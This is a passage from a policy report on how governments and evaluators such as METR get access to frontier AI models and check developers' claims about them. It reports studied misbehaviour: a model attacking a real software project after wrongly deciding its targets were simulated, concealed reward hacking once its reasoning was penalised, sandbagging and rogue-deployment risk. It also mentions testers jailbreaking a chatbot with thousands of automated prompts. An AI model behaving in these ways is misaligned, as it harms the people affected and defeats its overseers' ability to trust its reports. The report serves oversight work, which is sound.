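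Other objections concerned accountability. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over government power, filed records requests on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies shut out of early access cannot find out why.

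The White House science office quickly released a first batch of 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost nothing legible in them beyond the names of two officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

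Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the accompanying index. The government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model early. In the letter, the government warned that disclosure could do grave damage to national security.

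The government has its strongest case for withholding the messages. It argues that the lists of partners came from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence, which is the kind of material Exemption 4 is meant to protect. Hackers could also use a published list to learn which organisations had an unreleased model.

The case for withholding the framework looks weaker. The government did not claim that the seven pages contain developers' commercial secrets, which Exemption 4 would cover. It relied instead on exemptions for national security, for information that another statute protects, and for internal deliberation and presidential communications. The national security exemption requires proper classification, but in August the official described the framework as unclassified. An agency can sometimes classify a document later, and the pages may contain more than the leaks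 suggest. The framework is a finished document that officials have already discussed with companies, so it is hard to describe as deliberation, although the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in early November.

### CAISI's silence and its independence

CAISI had stopped publishing reports before the framework existed. On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*) that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites the Journal's explanation that officials were increasingly worried people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological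 weapons. The centre was to continue testing internally.

The case for secrecy has some merit, because a malicious user could learn what to try from a report that names the task at which a model is unexpectedly dangerous. But many of the centre's reports carried little such risk. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd accepted the need to protect sensitive systems and wanted the National Security Agency involved. He still asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", and pointed out that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

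The restrictions went beyond test reports. The CNN journalist Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had the centre delete its announcement of the May agreements, and later told it to stop communicating with the public. The centre could not meet with other agencies either. Some officials wanted to route testing through the National Security Agency, while others thought its rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

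In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months.

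Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but without published reports outsiders would struggle to detect it. The June export controls had already given developers a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses, and having testers report to the White House could strengthen that reason.

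Supporters of the change expect it to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a reasonable point about influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. People might listen to staff who are closer to the president. But the centre could still publish its findings after the move, and doing so regularly would be the simplest way to show that the move had not compromised them.

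### What a recipient can publish without the secrets

A recipient could start by publishing a summary of what it received. It might report that in one quarter it asked four developers for information about unreleased models, that three supplied everything and one declined two requests, and that its staff tested two models for three weeks each. Publishing this would not reveal how any model works, but legislators could see whether developers were cooperating, and developers would know that any refusal would be included in the published figures.

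Even a short statement can reveal confidential information. If an agency publishes a statement only when it has received nothing unusual, a missing statement suggests that it has received something unusual. METR's staff avoid denying that they have access for the same reason. The agency should therefore publish on fixed dates, in the same form every time, and late enough that the number of models does not reveal an upcoming launch.

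SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can, and to keep the full text for five years. The developer writes this explanation itself, but an official who has read the full version could add whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusion. For example, the official could write, "The redactions remove training methods and do not affect the finding on supervision." This would help readers while revealing almost nothing. A recipient should secure the right to publish such a note before it accepts the document, because the developer has less reason to agree once the official knows what the note would contain.

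The government could also publish its rules and keep its tests secret. Tech Policy Press suggests combining classified tests with a public threshold for computing or capability, so that developers know when a review applies to them. Export controls on chips already set public limits on performance. Regulators of medicines and vehicles protect companies' secrets without hiding their own criteria, though Tech Policy Press notes that these regulators also leave records that courts and outside experts can examine later.

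Legislators can hear material in closed briefings that is too sensitive even for a summary. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress. One bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Briefings are a limited check because the agency chooses what to present, and legislators who spot a problem may be unable to describe it in public. Legislators would learn more from a briefing if they brought technical staff with the right clearance and had a copy of the statement of what the agency received.

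An inspector general can look further, with the power to read an agency's files and question its staff. When a bank failure causes a large enough loss to the deposit insurance fund, the law requires the supervisor's inspector general to review how well the supervisor did its job. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the public could read such a review, along with supervisory letters that would normally have stayed secret. An inspector general could do the same for AI testing without waiting for a disaster, by sampling declarations each year and examining whether officials checked them and followed up on the gaps. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency both have inspectors general, but the Executive Office of the President does not, so a testing centre that moved there would lose this check.

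## Getting access to the right model in time

After a developer and a government agree on secrecy terms, the government's testers still need access to a model. They need it early enough for the company to act on their findings, but the model must also be close enough to the finished product for those findings to apply. These needs conflict because a company often keeps training and adjusting a model until shortly before release.

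### From Bletchley Park to the first tests

Government testing of unreleased models grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, joined ten countries and the European Union in supporting tests of the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcome, calls for tests before and after deployment. It does not set a deadline or specify which models a company should hand over, or in what form. It also makes each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models developed in its country. Most frontier developers are American, so the new British institute had a weak claim to the models it most wanted, although the statement recognises that other governments also have citizens to protect.

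Within months, the promise seemed to be failing. A 2024 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, citing a Politico report, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with UK AISI before release, and that only London-based Google DeepMind had.

Parliament could not find out whether this was true. In April 2024, the chair of the Commons science committee, Greg Clark, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had seen the models that companies were about to launch. Donelan replied that it was testing models before and after deployment, but that the choice of models was highly commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). This secrecy protected companies' launch plans, but it also hid whether any company had shared nothing.

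In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then called on the next government to name developers that had refused early access and to publish their reasons. The committee described such refusals as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. That is a generous reading of a text with so few specific obligations, but publishing the names would have been an easy way to hold developers to a vague promise. The government's answer had barely changed by January 2026. Asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a running commentary (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

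Access improved during 2024. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year without any statutory power, according to Hersey (2024), *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. One was a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released that June. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the launch, argued that this access was probably as shallow as possible, since Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post's argument infers a lot from a company's silence, but the concern about shallow access was sound, because testers with brief, restricted access to a model may miss abilities that its users later find.

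### The joint tests of late 2024

The American institute, CAISI (then called US AISI), and the British institute, UK AISI, published detailed accounts of two joint evaluations. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, measuring its skills in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Weeks later, they tested OpenAI's o1 for the same three skills (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and the companies received the initial findings before releasing the models.

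The models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands and write files, one step at a time, in a sealed-off computer environment. Staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the setup that might be lowering the model's performance. They fixed these faults and then ran the full set.

Both methodology sections mention "a limited period of access" but don't give the number of days. The institutes said this mattered because users would probably find ways to get more out of the models than the testers had and, in Sonnet's case, to bypass the safeguards more thoroughly. The testers had also spent far less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so a bigger budget might have raised the scores.

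The o1 test shows that results can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their software to help the model recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so they fixed more of them and ran all the tests again. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

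The scores were therefore hard to interpret. On 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, o1 solved 45% and the best older model in the comparison solved 35%. On the easier of two groups of tasks in a British set, o1 solved 79% and the best older model solved 90%. o1 may have been worse at those tasks, or it may have failed some because of its trouble with tools. The British set had only 47 tasks in total, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

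Tools mattered for Sonnet too. It scored well below human experts in almost every category of a biology benchmark without them, but beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had them. A tester who could only chat with the model would have misjudged that skill. UK AISI chose not to publish its own biology findings.

The institutes stated that their results did not show whether either model was safe to release, and that an updated version might perform differently. The Sonnet report gives two release dates for the model, 10 and 22 October. The error is harmless, but it shows why a name and a date are a poor way to record which version was tested. OpenAI acknowledged the institutes' tests in its safety document for o1 but left out the results.

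### More tests and fewer details in 2026

It is unclear how much CAISI's testing increased. NIST reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it counted tests from before and after release together and did not name the models, so the total could cover more than 40 models or repeated tests of a few. NIST also did not publish how long the testers had or what they found.

NIST also did not say which companies supply versions with reduced safeguards, or for which models. In classified settings, officials can use tasks too dangerous to write down elsewhere, such as steps in building a real weapon, but NIST did not say whether any such tests had taken place. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The centre's public reports stopped in June, and outsiders have had little chance of learning more since then.

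UK AISI has been more visible. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it Mythos, a model the company was keeping from the public because of its hacking ability. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, says no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing. UK AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists UK AISI's agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access to models before deployment.

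It is less clear what the UK's AI Security Institute knows about how companies make their models. The institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches" on its website, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies describe their methods to the institute in general terms but do not hand over records. An official relying on the institute's judgement of a model would need to know whether it had seen such records or only heard a general description.

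### The dispute over UK access

In early September 2026, Anthropic released an improved model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) called this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. That claim seems to conflict with the reports from early 2024, but the release certainly broke with recent practice.

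Anthropic did not explain the decision. The institute had recently reported that Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July, so someone there could easily have suspected that the decision was punishment for the report. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the two events.

Mythos 5.1 might have been an exception, since UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested waiting for the next launch before judging. That came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted for testing.

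Two days later, Politico reported the likely reason: the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Politico's account, as relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Anthropic appeared to have complied. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official justified the request "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had still allowed the British tests of Mythos in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, perhaps because American testers had already finished testing those models.

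Nobody reported a legal order. But the government had forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, and by July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A company in that position has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, quotes the minister as "very confident" about testing the latest models but "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when a country relies on someone else's technology. The reversal allows developers to share their models with the institute but does not require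 them to.

UK AISI had lost access because of a decision by the White House, and it had no agreement with the White House that would have prevented this. A better agreement with Anthropic would not have helped much, because Anthropic had not objected to the access. The usual fallback, testing a model after its release, was not available for Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic had limited the model to a set of American organisations.

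The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex responded that an institute dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would help more against a company that was merely reluctant than against one that Washington had told to wait. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but the company might then delay its British launch, and the institute would still have no model to test.

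As a more modest precaution, the two governments could agree in writing on how long an American review can take and which results the British will receive in the meantime. In the Bletchley statement, governments already expected to share test results with countries where a model will be deployed. UK AISI could also ask companies to tell it promptly if another government asks them to withhold a model. It would then at least know that the model existed, and would have less reason to suspect a problem in its relationship with the company.

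### Choosing what to ask for

Even with a willing developer, an official seldom gets every kind of access, so it helps to start from the claim that needs checking.

| Claim | Access that would test it | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | A version without safeguards, with good tools and weeks to test it | That nobody finds a better method later |
| The product refuses dangerous requests | The final version with every safeguard on | That customers get the same safeguards |
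| The company released the model that officials tested | The final weights, or a way to identify them | That customers' questions go to those weights |
| The model does not deliberately underperform in tests | Chain of thought, and preferably weights | That the written reasoning reflects what drives the model |
| The company has no stronger model | None; testing a delivered model cannot settle this | The whole claim |

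**An early checkpoint or the final model.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Testing one leaves the company time to respond, for instance by strengthening a filter or delaying the launch. If the checkpoint can already plan a serious cyberattack, the final model probably can too. If the checkpoint can't, the official learns little about the final model and has to trust the company that later training made no important difference. Testing only the final model removes that doubt, but by then the company may have announced a launch date. The best arrangement is to test a checkpoint thoroughly and repeat the most revealing tests on the final model.

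Governments can test a model through a remote interface or get a copy of its weights. With a remote interface, testers send questions to a model on the company's computers and can check how it behaves. They have to trust that the same model answers every time, that no hidden filter changes the answers, and that the company will not study the questions to prepare its next model. With the weights, testers can keep a fixed copy and repeat a test months later. They can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability it seemed to lack comes back, or examine its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. They still have to trust that the company uses the same weights and that its own engineers do not have much better tools for running them.

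Governments may not want to hold a model's weights, because they are a target for thieves. Testers could instead work on the company's premises, on a machine the testers control. The company could also give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing the fingerprint from testing with one from release would show whether the file had changed, provided that someone independent computed both.

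Testing a model with its safeguards on shows how hard they are to break, and testing it without them shows what the model can do. UK AISI's testers once got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax by sending it thousands of automated prompts, which showed how much effort it took to break the safeguards. A version that refused nothing would have answered at once, and the testers could have spent their time finding out whether the recipe would work. An official who gets only one version has to trust the company about what the other would show.

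A company that offers a model with "reduced" safeguards might switch off the filters around it but leave in place its trained tendency to refuse requests. A low test score could then reflect refusals rather than inability. The official should ask exactly which protections the company removed, and count refusals separately from failures.

Testers may get access to a model with or without its chain of thought, the written reasoning that can reveal whether it suspects a test or fails a task on purpose. UK AISI used such reasoning to investigate the July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replays of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Testers who saw only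 the model's actions would not have known that it had argued itself into believing the targets were simulated.

That finding is also a reason to be cautious about relying on the reasoning, because if a model can write down invalid justifications, an innocent-looking explanation is weak evidence of an innocent cause. The official also has to trust the company to supply the original text and not an edited summary.

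In a few days, testers can run tests they prepared in advance, and they sometimes find a serious flaw. UK AISI got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. A flaw found that quickly is as valid as one found in a month, but finding nothing in the same time suggests only that the danger is not easy to find. With weeks, testers can fix faults like those in o1 and build tools for the particular model.

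The amount of computing a model may use during testing matters as much as the number of days of access. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and even how fast AI seemed to be progressing. An agreement that promises three weeks of access with a low cap on computing may therefore be less useful than one that promises a week without a cap.

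Suppose a company offers a week with a remote interface and nothing else. If the official is mainly worried about what the model could do in the wrong hands, they should first ask for a version without safeguards, because testers who spend the week trying to get around refusals would learn little about the model's abilities. Next they should ask for a generous computing allowance, and then for access to the chain of thought. If the company will sell the model to the public, the official can wait for the version with safeguards, because the testers can buy access to it then. If the model will stay inside the company, the official should ask for both versions now.

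## Asking questions whose answers can be checked

Testing a delivered model cannot show whether the company has a stronger one, what its staff do with the models it keeps, or how it trained any of them. Officials have to ask about these things, and their wording largely determines whether anyone could later prove the answer wrong.

Suppose an official asks a company to describe its internal models. The company might reply that it uses a range of research models to support its engineers, with appropriate safeguards. That would be true whether the company had two weak models or ten strong ones that rewrite its training code overnight, so no later discovery could show that the reply was false.

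Companies' public safety claims have the same defect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too general to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence instead of verifying existing claims. A government that can put questions to a company can instead write the precise claim itself and have the company confirm or deny it.

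### Rewriting one request

The vague request first needs to specify a period that has already ended when the request arrives, such as the whole of November. If the official asks which models employees use "currently", the company can answer for whichever day suits it. If the official names a single date in the future, the company could switch a model off the day before. A past period is harder to prepare for, and it helps honest staff, who can look it up in their logs.

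A capability threshold keeps the list short enough to use, since a large developer may have hundreds of models, most of them small experiments. The official could ask only for models that match or beat the company's best public model on a named test, but a company that has never run the test on a model can truthfully say that it knows of no such score. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the benchmarks they recommend may be close to saturation, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. Adding a second threshold, based on the computing power used in training, is safer. The total should include the training of any earlier model the company started from. Otherwise the company could leave out a powerful model because the last stage of its training used little computing power.

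"In use" also needs a definition, because a model can run for weeks with no employee typing questions, called only by other software. Charnock and colleagues list the kinds of work that matter most: AI research, machine learning engineering, producing training data, running evaluations, safety research and maintaining the company's core systems. The official can adopt this list and count a model as in use if any person or program ran it for one of these purposes, even once. Trials should count too. The company can mark a model as "trial only", but it should not be able to omit the model for that reason. California's undefined term "extensively" may allow such omissions.

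With only these changes, leaving out a model would still be just an omission, so the company should also state that no other model met the conditions. The official can test little with that statement alone, but once the period, thresholds and definition are specified, a single counterexample can prove it false. The counterexample might be a log entry, an employee's recollection, or the company's own announcement, when it launches a model in February, that its engineers have relied on it since October.

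A named person should sign the answer, ideally someone senior enough to make other teams respond. A signature from a lawyer who consulted nobody gives little assurance, so the signatory should also state which records they searched and whom they asked. The official can then accept the usual qualification, "to the best of my knowledge", because they can see what that knowledge is based on.

Finally, the company should promise to correct the answer within a fixed time of learning that it was wrong. Otherwise, an employee who finds a forgotten model a month later has good reason to keep quiet. Corrections should be separate from updates, because an official who gets both in one letter may be unable to tell them apart. A correction means that the November list was already wrong in November, while an update reports a model that first qualified in December.

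The finished request might read:

> List every model that met both of these conditions at any time from 1 to 30 November 2026: (1) it matched or beat your best publicly available model on any test in Annex A, or its training, including the training of any model you built it from, used more computing power than the amount in Annex B; and (2) a person or program in your company ran it for a purpose in Annex C, including as a trial. For each model, give the date it first met both conditions and name the model you built it from. If you do not know whether a model qualifies, list it and explain why you are unsure. State that no other model met the conditions. The signatory must give their name and position, and describe the records they searched and the people they asked. Correct any error within ten working days of discovering it.

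A company can still lie in reply, but it would have to tell a specific lie that many of its employees could recognise. The request's length is a drawback, because lawyers will read every definition closely and a new kind of system might fall outside all of them. It helps to end by asking whether the company knows of anything else that its own researchers would consider essential to judging the danger. A false answer to this question is harder to disprove, but the question covers things the official did not think of.

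### What to ask about

Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They wrote the questions for public reports as well as confidential ones, so an official who has to check the answers will want to make some of the questions more precise.

On capabilities, Charnock and colleagues would ask how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and where their abilities have jumped ahead. They would also ask what share of the company's internal AI use, measured in computing power or text processed, went to internal models, averaged over the previous month. That question already specifies a unit and a period, so the answer could be checked against usage records. The question about benchmark scores still needs to include the tools, computing limit and date of each run.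 They suggest telling regulators at once which model descends from which, and telling the public after a short delay to protect research strategy.

The usage questions cover tasks, autonomy and expert review of changes to the training pipeline, the software and procedures that produce new models. One is how long models generally run without human steering. If most sessions last ten minutes but a few agents run unattended all weekend, "generally minutes" is a true answer that omits the sessions the official most needs to know about. The official should ask for the longest session of the month as well as the typical one. The share of changes that an expert reviews can also mislead, because an engineer who approves 400 changes a day has reviewed them only in a formal sense. If the company also gives the number of changes and reviewers, the official can estimate how much attention each change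 received, then pick twenty changes and ask for the record of each review.

Secrecy matters most for safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can generally describe its alignment practices without exposing a weak point. For safeguards, an official can often ask for numbers instead of designs: how many of last month's agent sessions the company's monitor examined, how many alerts it raised and how many of those a person read. Someone who stole these figures could learn little from them, and the official could compare them with the company's logs.

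Questions about governance cover prohibited uses, who has access to internal models, which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it plans to respond. Officials learn more by asking about the last time someone applied a rule than by asking what the rules are. A company can answer the general question truthfully by copying out its policies, which reveals little about whether anyone follows them. For example, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress tests before it deployed Mythos Preview widely inside the company. An official could ask when those 24 hours began and ended, what the testers found and when the first ordinary team got access.

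If a company will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions, chosen for their large benefit and small burden: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, which safety mitigations are in place, and what proportion of training-pipeline changes an expert reviews. Only the last has a numerical answer. They gave lower priority to asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long each had run. That order may suit a public report, but an official who wants to know whether a list is complete should put the number of active deployments near the top, because computing records or employees might contradict the company's answer.

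They recommend a new report after every significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. They also discuss a proposal that the company report again whenever something invalidates its safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough. This would avoid a lot of repetitive paperwork, but it works only if the company notices the change and admits that it matters, so the 90-day deadline is the more dependable part of the rule.

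### Why training history matters

Training has no category of its own in that scheme, although an official who does not know how a company trained a model can badly misread other evidence about it. Google gave an example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

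The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%. The share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An official who read the model's reasoning from before and after that run, but didn't know about the penalty, would see far fewer admissions after it and might well report that the model had become more honest in its work. Someone who knew about the penalty would give the drop in admissions little weight and examine what the model did. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

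The accident also shows why the wording of the question matters. If an official had asked whether the company penalises a model's reasoning, an honest employee who knew only the policy would have said no. A better question is whether any reward or penalty depended on the written reasoning, by design or by mistake, in any training run that led to the model. The official should then ask how the company checked, because an employee who has read only the policy will not be able to answer.

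Anthropic discovered a similar problem after an outsider asked questions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

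The correction affected METR's judgement of the model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably conceal bad motives during complex tasks, partly because it would have to work out how to do so without writing anything down. METR replied that a model might learn in training not to mention such motives, especially if the training had put pressure on its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, in part because Opus 4 was not very capable. The same answer about training could change the conclusion for a stronger model. In its proposal for assessing developers, METR now asks whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

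### METR's assurance checklist

METR's reviews are the best documented trial of this kind of questioning. METR is not a government body and cannot compel anyone to answer, although it partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. It takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of developers' models.

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, METR tested the model's abilities itself and used an "assurance checklist" to ask OpenAI to confirm assumptions behind the analysis. Readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed. Sato, a METR staff member, said on the forum LessWrong that the published version omitted some of the checklist's details and specific language, as well as longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

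The review of Anthropic's pilot report, published that October, reproduces a similar checklist in full but omits the company's answers. The checklist has ten assumptions, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Several concern the chain of thought, including whether the company had altered it or trained it to look acceptable to humans. Others concern METR's access, such as whether company staff had tools or settings that brought out abilities METR could not see.

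The best items would be easy to disprove if they were false. One required Anthropic to confirm that nobody had observed the model, including earlier versions, deliberately doing badly in evaluations at any point in training. METR also required Anthropic to have run monitoring that should have detected this behaviour. Without that condition, a company that had never looked for the behaviour could truthfully confirm that nobody had observed it.

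Some other items depend on opinion. Anthropic had to confirm that the model had no "surprising" innovations that METR had not heard about. Engineers who have worked on a technique for a year may no longer find it surprising, so they could confirm this in good faith even if METR didn't know about something important. An official could instead list kinds of innovation, such as a memory shared by many copies of a model, and ask about each.

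METR then tried to check the answers against what employees knew. It asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to staff, so that anyone who disagreed could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. An official who wants both checks should do the interviews first, since staff who have read the official answers can no longer give independent ones. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person and found no substantial inconsistency between that person's account and the company's answers. One interview is very little evidence, but the method takes little effort, and a government could improve it by choosing ten people from a staff list.

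METR also asked for more detail in five areas, including the pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic supplied evidence about its monitors' accuracy and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It explained how it had estimated the growth in computing between models, but METR could not directly verify the figures. Anthropic also stated that it had received no whistleblower reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy, but METR had no evidence for this beyond the statement itself.

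The exchange improved the risk report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. But METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of the company's claims, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Such a developer could coach its volunteers or read each assumption as narrowly as possible. Reviewers are better protected if they ask for existing records, as METR did with some of Anthropic's internal documents, because the company did not write those for the reviewers.

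### The reviews of 2026

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR extended its questioning to four companies at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

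The companies had no right to approve the report, but until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its judgement, and that it had held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A government would face some of the same pressure under a voluntary agreement. It should at least require public notice when a developer withdraws, because developers with something to hide are the most likely to withdraw silently.

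METR also kept reviewing Anthropic's own reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about another risk, that a model might automate AI research. METR criticised the sample size of a survey Anthropic had used as evidence, and the framing and level of detail of the survey's questions. Officials who receive survey results should therefore ask for the questionnaire as well.

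The most recent reviews took place under two sets of terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms, under which a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and METR would publish its results. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

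The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material.

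The five exercises for which the terms are clearest compare as follows.

| Exercise | What the company supplied | What METR tested or calculated | What rested on the company's word | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | The model, some of its reasoning and checklist answers | The model's abilities | The checklist answers | Some redactions; no effect on conclusions, according to Sato |
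| Anthropic pilot review, 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data and checklist answers | Earlier measurements of the models' abilities; one staff interview | Computing estimates, most facts about training, the lack of whistleblower reports | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models with raw reasoning, and information on their use and monitoring | The models | That these were the most capable models; most details of their use | No veto over the report; companies could redact their information or leave silently |
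| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Nothing new | The facts in the report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | A private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Rates of progress, from Anthropic's data | That the data were accurate and complete | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

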